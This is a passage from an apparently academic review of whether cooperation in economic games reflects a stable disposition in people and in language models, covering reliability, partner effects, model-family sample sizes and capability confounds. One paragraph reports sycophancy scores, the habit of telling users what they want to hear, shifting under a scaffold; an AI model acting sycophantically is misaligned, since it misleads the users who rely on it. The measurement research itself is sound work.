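| Giving in the dictator game | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
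| Contributing to a public good | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Restraint in using a common resource | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Helping in the Zurich Prosocial Game | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Punishing unfairness to oneself | −0.05 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Punishing unfairness to someone else | 0.09 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Refusing ultimatum offers | −0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Refusing offers when only the refuser loses money | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.46 |

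The two factors were almost unrelated in both studies. This is evidence against the theory of strong reciprocity, which holds that one tendency makes people both cooperate and punish those who don't. It also means that a score averaging ultimatum game refusals with dictator game giving would combine two tendencies that have little to do with each other in people.

The cooperation factor is real but not very strong. Its loadings are around 0.5, so cooperation in two games should correlate at about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is close to the correlations in Norway and the United States. The factor accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in a typical cooperation measure. The rest is due to chance or is specific to the game.

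The choice of games also helped. The 2017 team dropped the stag hunt because it loaded weakly on both factors. In that game, both players do best by cooperating, but each risks a low payoff if the other doesn't. The team dropped two more games because their loadings changed with the participants' mood.

The main purpose of both experiments was to change people's moods. In 2017, people who expected to spend ten minutes with puppies scored 0.47 higher on the cooperation factor than a control group, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 1. Cooperativeness could still be a stable trait if everyone's score shifted equally, but the 2021 experiment suggests that this doesn't happen. The researchers frightened some participants with the prospect of a simulated job interview and angered others by unfairly criticizing an essay. Two weeks later, they measured social value orientation, which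 is how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own.

In the control group, people with a prosocial orientation scored 0.56 higher on the cooperation factor than people with a selfish one. The gap was 1.17 among angry participants and only 0.07 among frightened ones, so a study of only frightened people would have found almost no link between social value orientation and cooperation. The groups were small, so the gaps are uncertain, but the difference in cooperation between frightened and angry selfish people was too large to attribute to chance.

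### Games against questionnaires

People's behaviour in different games may correlate partly because all the games involve dividing small sums with strangers on a screen. Binder and colleagues therefore compared behaviour in games with answers to a questionnaire about everyday behaviour. The questionnaire covered helping, punishing unfair group members and moral courage (confronting powerful people who do wrong). Across 22 studies, 5,806 people answered it, and 1,843 of them also played games.

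Self-reported helping correlated at 0.27 with dictator game giving. Moral courage correlated at 0.24 with a new task in which participants could send a message confronting an authority figure who was acting unfairly. The researchers had hoped for correlations above 0.30. Self-reported punishment correlated at less than 0.20 with punishment in the games, and it didn't predict who would pay to punish free-riders in a public goods game. Self-reported punishment did predict how much people demanded in the ultimatum game.

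Different traits correlated much more strongly within the questionnaire. The correlation was 0.60 between helping and moral courage, and 0.63 between moral courage and punishment. This is a poor result by Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, under which the same trait measured by different methods should correlate more strongly than different traits measured by the same method. The comparison is slightly unfair because the questionnaire correlations exclude random error, while the correlations between the games and the questionnaire include it. But assuming reliabilities of 0.6 for the dictator game and 0.8 for the helping scale, the corrected correlation between them is 0.27/√(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.39, still well below 0.60.

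The results for discriminant validity were better. Helping didn't predict punishment or confronting the authority figure, and moral courage didn't predict giving. The one exception was that people who reported more punishing gave slightly less in the dictator game.

Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, found even weaker links between personality and how people played. They used 21 personality scales to measure four broad tendencies: unconditional concern for others, conditional concern, self-regulation and beliefs about how prosocial other people are. They theorized that each would matter in different games. For example, beliefs about others should matter most when a player's earnings depend on what others will do. Several weeks after the questionnaires, each participant played one game once for real money.

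In the games where the theory predicted a link, the tendencies explained between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of the variance in choices, less than the 2.5 percent Popov and Thielmann had set as the smallest meaningful effect. The largest effect was for beliefs about others in the public goods game. Unconditional concern, the tendency closest to a cooperative disposition, explained 1.7 percent of the variance in how much people sent in the trust game and 0.7 percent in public goods contributions. With only 300 to 400 people in each analysis, the study couldn't reliably show that a tendency mattered more in one game than in another.

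### Many choices and single choices

Popov and Thielmann's results are weaker evidence against the cooperative phenotype than they seem, because they concern single choices, which vary a lot by chance. Binder and colleagues cite retest correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks and the 0.36 over 124 days, all lower than psychologists expect from a test used to assess individuals. If two games each have a reliability of 0.6, correcting the Norwegian correlation of 0.22 for unreliability raises it to 0.37. With reliabilities of 0.36, it rises to 0.61, although this may be too high because some people may really have changed over the four months.

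Averaging over several games removes much of the chance. If every pair of games correlates at *r*, then an average of *k* games correlates with an average of *k* other games at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

and with a single new game at

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.22, the results are:

| Games in the average | Correlation with an average of as many other games | Correlation with one new game |
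|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The same people can therefore look consistent or erratic, depending on what the researcher is trying to predict. A person's average over eight games is a good predictor of how they will behave over eight others. But it accounts for only about 15 percent of the variance in their next decision, and no number of games could raise that above 22 percent. The average is therefore useful to a company that wants to know how a person, or a language model, will generally treat its customers over many decisions. It is much less useful to someone worried about a single very damaging decision.

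Random error doesn't explain all of the disagreement between questionnaires and games. Popov and Thielmann's method already removes it from the personality scores. If we also correct for the game's reliability of 0.36, their largest effect rises only from 1.8 to 5 percent of the variance. Questionnaires and games therefore seem to measure mostly different things.

Averaging also strengthens anything else the games have in common, including confusion about the rules. Strømland and colleagues see signs of this confusion in an experiment where contributions showed a rising pattern even when the partners were computers.

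### When the partner is a machine

All of these games were between people. Other studies replace one player with a machine. This reverses the case of a language model playing with a person, but it shows whether cooperativeness can persist when the partner changes in humans, the only species for which we have good evidence of it.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies comparing how people respond to human partners and to machines that perform the same role equally well. The machines included robots, chatbots and virtual characters. The gaps below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people showed less of the behaviour with machines.

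| Behaviour | Gap | 95 percent confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as giving in the dictator game | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

A gap of 0.65 means that the average person facing a machine is less generous than about 74 percent of people facing a human. The contrast with the other two rows makes sense if people care less about a machine's payoff. Giving to a machine in the dictator game helps nobody, but in a strategic game people still have to consider how their partner's choices affect them. This suggests that much of the cooperation in strategic games doesn't depend on concern for the partner.

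A bargaining experiment shows how self-interest can keep offers to a machine high. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The players took turns making up to three offers, and with each new stage, the first player's points lost 40 percent of their value and the second player's lost 60 percent.

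If both players cared only about points, the first should offer 16. In the third and last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would by then be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36. To avoid that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in stage two, also worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40 points, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, so an immediate offer of 16 is just enough.

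People opened with 41.7 points on average when facing a person and 38.2 when facing GPT-5.4. They offered an equal split in 27 of 130 cases with people and 9 of 130 with the AI. Both averages are far above 16, and offering that much to GPT-5.4 was probably prudent, because it rejected about 15 percent of the offers it received. GPT-5.4 itself opened with 40 points in 128 of 130 cases.

In a third condition, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's payment. Average offers hardly changed, at 38.3 points, but people accepted 97.6 percent of the AI's unequal offers, compared with 86.0 percent when its points benefited nobody. Fu and colleagues attribute this to concern for the other person. But they told each participant only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so some may instead have accepted to protect their own money.

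Each person in Osaka faced only one kind of partner, so we can compare the groups' averages, but we can't tell whether the people who were most generous to humans would also have been most generous to GPT-5.4. The meta-analysis has the same limitation because it combines differences between averages.

### The same people with both kinds of partner

One large experiment has the data needed to check whether people keep the same order, from least to most cooperative, when their partner changes. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recruited 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played five games. Sometimes an early version of ChatGPT made the decision for the other participant, who still received the money. In four of the six treatments, participants answered each question twice, once in case a human had decided and once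 in case ChatGPT had.

People were less cooperative toward ChatGPT than toward other people in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 percent cooperated with a human and 49 percent with the AI. They rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, although it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. They also said they cared less about equality when the AI made the decision. Having used ChatGPT before didn't significantly reduce the effect. When participants didn't know whether a human or the AI would decide, they behaved much as they did with humans.

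Dvorak and colleagues analysed the averages, but their published figures also imply how strongly the two answers correlate. The test statistic *t* for a difference between two answers from the same *n* people gives the standard deviation of the individual differences:

*s*(difference) = average difference × √*n* / *t*.

For the prisoner's dilemma this is 0.07 × √1,936 / 6.32 = 0.49. The more strongly two answers correlate, the less their difference varies, and the correlation is

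*r* = (*s*(human)² + *s*(AI)² − *s*(difference)²) / (2 × *s*(human) × *s*(AI)).

Both answers have a standard deviation of 0.50, so *r* = (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.24)/0.50 = 0.52. The same calculation works for the other decisions. The last column shows how far each correlation could be off because the published averages are rounded.

| Decision | With a human | With ChatGPT | Implied correlation | Possible range |
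|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.65 |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.73 |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Smallest acceptable ultimatum offer | 4.12 | 4.17 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

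In the prisoner's dilemma, a correlation of 0.52 means that about 40 percent of people cooperated with both partners and 35 percent with neither. Another 16 percent cooperated only with the human and 9 percent only with the AI, so average cooperation was 7 points lower with the AI. About three quarters of people made the same choice with both partners, compared with the half expected if the two choices were unrelated.

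The correlations are lowest for sending money in the trust game and much higher for returning it. This could be because only sending depends on trust, and people may disagree about how much to trust an AI. If so, concern for others may carry over to a new kind of partner better than trust does. But sending was a yes-or-no choice while returning allowed many amounts, which could explain part of the difference.

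These correlations are much higher than those between different games, which ranged from about 0.05 to 0.31 in the four countries. People's rank relative to one another seems to change less when the partner changes than when the game does. But the participants gave both answers in one sitting, to questions that differed only in who would decide, so a wish to be consistent could have raised the correlations considerably. A person also always received the money, so someone who was generous in both cases was being generous to a human both times. To test whether the most generous people would still be the most generous if the machine's earnings went to nobody, researchers would need the same people to play against both a person and a machine with no human beneficiary, preferably weeks apart.

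## Language models as a sample of test-takers

The correlation of 0.52 between people's choices with human and AI partners came from 1,936 participants, and another team could repeat that experiment next year with new participants from the same population. Affonso's comparison of cooperation among language models covers 25 models from seven developers. Newer versions replace these models within months, and a researcher can rerun any of them as often as the budget allows.

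Kearns doubts that models form a population. Developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the available models change quickly, and a model's size strongly affects most of its scores. This doubt matters for the claim that cooperation with AI systems predicts cooperation with people, because that claim is about models in general, including ones that nobody has built yet. A company choosing between four particular models doesn't need a population, because it can test all four.

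### How much 25 models can tell

We can calculate the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* independent models by converting it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.50, *z* is 0.549. With 25 models the standard error is 1/√22 = 0.213, so the 95 percent interval for *z* runs from 0.549 − 1.96 × 0.213 = 0.131 to 0.967. Converting back gives correlations from 0.13 to 0.75.

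| Independent models | 95 percent interval around an observed 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

If a study of 25 models found a correlation of 0.50 between scores with AI partners and scores with people, we couldn't tell whether the true correlation was 0.13 or 0.75. At 0.13, scores with AI partners would account for less than 2 percent of the variance in scores with people, and the test would be nearly useless. At 0.75 they would account for 56 percent, and the test would be rather good.

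In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe how a small sample misled them. Two safety tests, one of recognising harmless behaviour and one of declining harmful tasks, had a rank correlation of +0.02 across 18 models. With only seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

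### Models come in families

The table assumes that models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Among the 349 models in its largest sample, those from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size were more likely to make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

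Biologists have the same problem with species. According to *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015), related species carry less information than the same number of independent ones, in extreme cases no more than a single species. For *n* models in families of equal size *m*, a standard approximation is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between members of a family. Seven developers with 25 models have 3.57 each on average. If we assume that ρ is 0.6, the effective number is 25/(1 + 2.57 × 0.6) = 9.8. **Twenty-five models then carry about as much information as ten independent ones**, and the interval around 0.50 includes zero.

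This figure is rough because the formula is for an average score and Affonso's families are unequal, with 8, 6, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1 models. Using the real sizes gives 6.5 for a simple average and about 9 for a correlation between two scores that are both similar within families. A ρ of 0.6 may also be too high for cooperation, since OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, even though Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variance in cooperation than model size or reasoning ability did. With ρ at 0.3, the formula gives 14.

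On the other hand, the formula treats different developers as unrelated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. We can't apply that number directly to cooperation scores, because a habit that all models share shifts every score equally and doesn't change the correlation between two tests. But if some developers' models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, the effective number of models would be even smaller.

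Adding more models from the same seven developers does little to raise the effective number, which stays below 7/0.6, or about 12, however many are added. Adding developers raises it much more. Contreras also tested 25 models but took them from 17 developers, which gives an effective number of 19.5 by the same rough formula. Researchers can also check how much any one family affects a result by leaving out each family in turn. When Wang and colleagues did this, their correlation, which was +0.02 with all families included, ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

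### Why re-runs don't add test-takers

Contreras ran every question 30 times on each of 25 models, which gives 750 sets of answers. Repeated runs of the same model are not independent test-takers, so Contreras weighted them to count each model once in the factor analysis. Treating all 750 sets as independent would make the interval around a correlation of 0.50 misleadingly narrow, at 0.44 to 0.55.

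*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation across runs of one model as noise around a single fixed judgment, while variation across people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence. The model's answers stayed highly stable even when the researchers raised its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to 2.0.

Re-runs make each model's score more precise, which helps with questions about one model, such as whether it cooperates less when the prompt calls its partner an AI. With 1,000 independent decisions under each label and a cooperation rate near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. But re-running one model can't show whether the next model will behave the same way.

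### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory is a way to work out which kind of extra testing would help. It splits the variance in scores by source, then predicts how consistent the scores would be under different designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method for cases where models grade students' writing, whereas here the models are the test-takers.

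Suppose a group of models plays several games with each kind of partner, and the variance in their cooperation scores divides as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | Some models cooperate more in general |
| Model by partner kind | 20 | Some models favour people and others favour AI systems |
| Model by game | 30 | Some models cooperate more in particular games |
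| The rest | 10 | Chance, and combinations of partner kind and game |

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from the first row. Averaging over partner kinds divides the variance in the second row by the number of kinds, and averaging over games divides the variance in the third row by the number of games. Averaging over both divides the variance in the last row by the product of these two numbers.

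| Partner kinds | Games | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40/(40 + 20 + 3 + 1) | 0.63 |
| 1 | 100 | 40/(40 + 20 + 0.3 + 0.1) | 0.66 |
| 2 | 10 | 40/(40 + 10 + 3 + 0.5) | 0.75 |

Playing the first ten games with people as well raises the coefficient by 0.12, while adding ninety more games with AI partners raises it by 0.03. Repeating the same games adds even less. If the last row were entirely chance variation between runs, running each of the ten games a thousand times would raise the first coefficient from 0.625 to 0.635. Kishore gets a similar result in simulated data, where five runs raise a coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, but four ratings spread over two prompts and two models give 0.88.

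We can use the same variances to calculate how closely the two kinds of score agree. With unlimited testing, a model's score with either kind of partner would have a variance of 40 + 20 = 60, of which the two scores share 40. **The true scores with AI partners and with people therefore correlate at 40/60 = 0.67.** Playing more games with AI partners could not raise the correlation above that, so even a perfectly measured AI-partner score would leave 56 percent of the variance in scores with people unexplained.

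A researcher who tested only AI partners wouldn't see the problem, because the 40 and the 20 would merge into one variance of 60 and the coefficient for ten games would be 60/64 = 0.94. That coefficient is accurate for games with AI partners. How well the score applies to people depends on the size of the second row, which nobody can estimate without varying the partner. If it were 5, the true scores would correlate at 0.89, and if it were 80, at 0.33.

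These results rest on several assumptions:

- The ten games are a random sample of the games we care about, and the models play the same ten with both kinds of partner. Ten versions of the prisoner's dilemma would not meet this condition.
- Scores vary equally with both kinds of partner, and how far a model departs from its general level with one kind says nothing about its departure with the other.
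- We know the variances. In practice we would have to estimate them from a few related models.
- Only the order of the models matters. If every model cooperated 20 points more with people, none of these numbers would change.

The calculation also treats the two partner kinds as a random sample from many kinds, but human and AI are fixed categories, and once we have tested both, there is no other kind to generalise to. Half of the second row then counts as part of what we want to measure in a model's average over the two, so the coefficient for ten games is (40 + 10)/(40 + 10 + 3 + 0.5) = 0.93 instead of 0.75. This coefficient applies only to the average. A model with a very reliable average could still treat humans and AIs quite differently, so the 0.67 is more useful here.

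Estimating the variances from real models is hard. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety tests, with the models used directly or inside one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. The coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide because the study had only six models, despite the large number of responses.

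### Does the test mean the same with both partners?

The assumption of equal variance is part of a larger one, measurement invariance. To state it exactly, we add a starting level to the factor formula and write it separately for each game and each kind of partner:

score = starting level + loading × disposition + remainder.

Statisticians distinguish three degrees of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

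| Degree | What must be the same with people and AI partners | What we can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which games depend on the disposition | The general pattern |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between models |
| Scalar | Also the starting levels | Average levels of the disposition |

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a starting level of 50 with both kinds of partner. The dictator game starts at 35 with people but only 20 with AI partners, because giving points to a program helps nobody. Both games have a loading of 10. A model whose disposition is one unit above average scores 60 in the prisoner's dilemma with either partner, but in the dictator game it scores 45 with people and 30 with AI partners. Its average is 52.5 with people and 45 with AI partners, a gap of 7.5 points even though its disposition is the same. The gap would be bigger if the test had more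 dictator games, and would disappear if it had only prisoner's dilemmas. Human players show something like this pattern, since they give machines much less in dictator-type games but change their strategic choices very little.

Unequal loadings can hide differences between models. If the dictator game's loading were 10 with AI partners and 2 with people, two models that differed by 10 points with AI partners would differ by only 2 with people, even though the difference in their dispositions was the same.

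Gringras found that models can respond in opposite ways to the same change in test conditions. One scaffold split each question into parts for several copies of a model to answer. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse inside this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts, so the change in format may explain some of these differences. Changing a model's partner in a game could also change the format, for example if people play through a chat window and programs through a table of payoffs.

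A formal test of invariance fits the factor model to both partner conditions and checks whether forcing the loadings, and then the intercepts, to be equal makes the fit worse. Five games with two kinds of partner give ten scores and 45 correlations, and 25 language models are far too few to estimate these well. The test would detect only very large differences, so passing it would be weak evidence of invariance. It is more practical to run each language model many times and check whether changing the partner shifts its scores in every game by a similar amount. If only the dictator game score changes, a change in general disposition is a poor explanation.

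### When the factor is really capability

When researchers test enough models, they find general factors, at least in tests of ability. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests, including mathematics, reading and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on 10 tests.

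Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors like those in human intelligence, but the statistical model with those factors produced negative variances, which are impossible. They chose a bifactor model after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with language model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

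Kearns's dominant factor, which disappeared once the statistical model included size, accounted for 72 percent of the variance that 19 reasoning tasks shared across 4,395 models. But that statistical model also changed the scale of the scores. A version with the new scale and no size term split the factor in almost the same way, into parts of 41, 37 and 14 percent instead of 41, 36 and 14. The change of scale therefore seems to explain most of the split. Removing the effect of size did lower the average correlation between tasks, from 0.64 to 0.48, but size doesn't explain the correlation that remains.

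Scale matters for cooperation rates too, because they are also percentages. Kearns's scale, which is based on the odds of a correct answer, stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. On an odds-based scale, that gap is as large as the one between 50 and 82 percent. In a factor analysis of the raw percentages, the two models would look nearly identical.

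Capability could easily produce a false cooperation factor. Suppose larger models cooperate more with AI partners and also more with people, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and each score. Even if nothing else links the two scores, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. To remove the effect of size, we calculate the partial correlation,

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

where *r* is the correlation between the two scores and *a* and *b* are their correlations with size. If the scores correlate at 0.60, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.22. With 25 independent models, its 95 percent interval runs from −0.21 to 0.57.

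Affonso's data suggest this is a real danger. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its four larger models about 70 percent. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48 percent of cases, far more than GPT-5 Mini and Nano. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a similar pattern in safety tests, around half of which were closely tied to general capability and computing power. However, small samples can exaggerate such ties. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between general knowledge and recognising harmless behaviour fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

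Adjusting for capability isn't always right. If larger models cooperate more because they have learned more thoroughly to consider others, size is a cause of the disposition, and removing its effect would discard part of what we want to measure. A correlation that comes from size can also help predict how a small model and a large one will differ, but it doesn't help someone choose between two large models of similar ability, which is probably the more common decision. Researchers should therefore report the correlation both with and without the adjustment. Many developers keep the sizes of their models secret, so researchers may have to use scores on ability tests instead.

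### Borrowing a larger sample

Researchers can get thousands of cases by using fine-tuned variants, which are copies of a model that someone has trained further. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and cut them to 591, mostly by removing near-copies. Their results were much the same with 1,599 or 2,415 models, so near-copies didn't distort the factor much in that case. But near-copies add less information than the same number of independent models would. The website's later leaderboard, which Kearns used, covered 64 architectures. If we treat each architecture as a family whose models correlate at 0.6 with each other, the 4,395 models provide about as much information as 106 independent ones.

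Open models also differ from the commercial products that most people use, and they can become unavailable. Three months after Ilić and Gignac downloaded their data, 264 of the models were no longer on the site. If researchers make the variants themselves, the differences between them reflect whatever the researchers chose to train. Factor analysis of these variants can show which behaviours change together under training, but not whether commercial models differ along the same dimension.

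Adding personas is an even easier way to get more cases, but it again measures differences between characters rather than between models, and it makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose 25 models each play 50 characters, from saintly to ruthless, which gives 1,250 cases. Characters account for 80 percent of the variance in cooperation and models for 20 percent. Scores with AI partners and with people correlate at 0.9 across characters, because a ruthless character is ruthless to everyone, but at 0 across models. The correlation over all 1,250 cases is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, and a calculation that treats the cases as independent gives a narrow interval of 0.69 to 0.75. This estimate wouldn't help someone choose a model, because in this example a model's cooperation with AI partners doesn't predict its cooperation with people.

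The personas are still worth running if researchers treat them, like the games, as conditions for testing each model. Averaging each model's scores over the 50 personas and then correlating the averages would give a result close to zero, which is correct in this example, and would return the sample size to 25.

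## Whether models that cooperate in one game cooperate in others

If language models have a general cooperative disposition, those that cooperate more than others in the prisoner's dilemma should also contribute more to public goods, give more in the dictator game and send more in the trust game, even when the kind of partner stays the same. Affonso has the most data on this and interprets it as evidence of "strategic personalities", meaning profiles that are consistent across games and differ between developers.

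Ten of the 38 games test cooperation. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. The other 28 games cover coordination, fairness, trust, bargaining, auctions, risk and how many steps ahead a player reasons. The models had no system prompt, and their partner was described only as "another player", so the scores don't show how they treat a partner they take to be a person or a program.

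The models played many of these games similarly. Their coordination rates all fell between 62 and 85 percent. Cooperation rates varied more, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On a trust index from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored lowest at 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 highest at 0.66. Affonso concludes that models that cooperate more also tend to trust more, but that how much a model demands in bargaining is unrelated to how much it cooperates.

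### The missing correlations

The natural way to check these conclusions is to correlate the 25 models' behavior in each game with their behavior in the others, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports such correlations. The paper's only factor analysis uses five measures of playing style in each game, such as how predictable a model's choices are and how much they shift in the last round. The two largest components account for 24.8 and 10.1 percent of the variance. With 25 models and 190 measures, pure noise would give a largest component of about 8 percent, so the models seem to differ systematically in style. But this analysis can't show whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is also generous in the dictator game.

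The supplement does give each developer's average for cooperation and for trust:

| Developer | Models | Cooperation (percent) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4 | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8 | 0.41 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3 | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9 | 0.59 |

The two columns correlate at 0.09, or at 0.79 without Meta. Meta's only model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, rarely cooperates but has a higher trust score than the average Anthropic model. (Some of these averages differ by up to 5 points from the plain averages of the models' own cooperation rates, but the plain averages give similar correlations.) Seven developers are too few to settle whether trust and cooperation go together, and a result that depends this much on one model is weak evidence that they do.

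The evidence on bargaining is also limited. Affonso writes that a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time doesn't demand less, citing cross-play demands that all fell between 32 and 51 percent of the total. But the four Claude models that cooperate about that often weren't in cross-play. The same paper reports that Anthropic's models demand 32 to 41 percent and OpenAI's newest models demand more, which suggests that cooperative models may well demand less.

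The cooperation rate draws on ten games, but about three quarters of the frontier models' cooperation trials should be prisoner's dilemmas, because the design provides 13 programmed opponents in each prisoner's dilemma and only three in most other games. A single model's cooperation rate also varies a lot between trials. The standard deviation across Claude Opus 4.6's individual trials is 34 points, compared with about 20 across the averages of the 25 models. Some of the variation within a model comes from its opponents and some from the game, and the published tables don't separate the two.

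### Different opponents for different models

Affonso had sixteen mostly smaller models play each other, copies of themselves and programmed strategies, with five trials for each combination of opponent and game. The nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only the programmed strategies, with one trial per combination.

Most of the models reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend partly on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents. In the published results, Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 5.1 percent after an opponent defected. We can therefore estimate that with Opus's opponents it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time (0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1).

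| | With Opus's opponents | With Haiku's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 37% |

The gap in cooperation between Anthropic's small and large models is 31 points when each faces its own opponents, but only 17 or 12 points when both face the same ones. Roughly half of the gap could therefore come from whom they played. This may be an overestimate, because some opponents respond to how the model plays. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates more with Opus partly because Opus cooperates more with it.

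The clustering by developer is also uncertain. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation but supports this only with the developers' averages and ranges. The developer accounts for 40 percent of the variance in the 25 published cooperation rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average, and for at least 40 percent about one time in eight. In a separate analysis of the words models use to explain their moves, Anthropic's models resembled one another but OpenAI's did not, and the overall pattern disappeared when Anthropic's models were removed.

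### What changes between versions

The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models and the rise among Google's show that a cooperation score can quickly go out of date, but they are less convincing as trends. The OpenAI sequence starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Cooperation still falls sharply among the Mini versions alone, from 50.3 percent to 38.5 and then 6.3. But the larger OpenAI models went from 53.7 percent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 for GPT-5.3, then back to 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Google's rise also reversed, from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

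Affonso's advice to test each new version of a model is sound. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation falls by a factor of eight and defection nearly doubles, from about 50 to 94 percent. Affonso's warning that a company making this upgrade would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently" is mistaken, because 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

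### The same average from different behaviour

Two models can cooperate equally often for different reasons, which makes the cooperation rate a questionable measure of a single disposition. GPT-4.1 Mini and Ministral 14B faced similar opponents and cooperated 38.5 and 37.5 percent of the time. But GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more often than Ministral after its partner had cooperated (62.9 versus 48.3 percent of rounds) and less often after its partner had defected (5.6 versus 24.1 percent). GPT-4.1 Mini would therefore be the more cooperative model with a partner who always cooperates, and Ministral with one who always defects.

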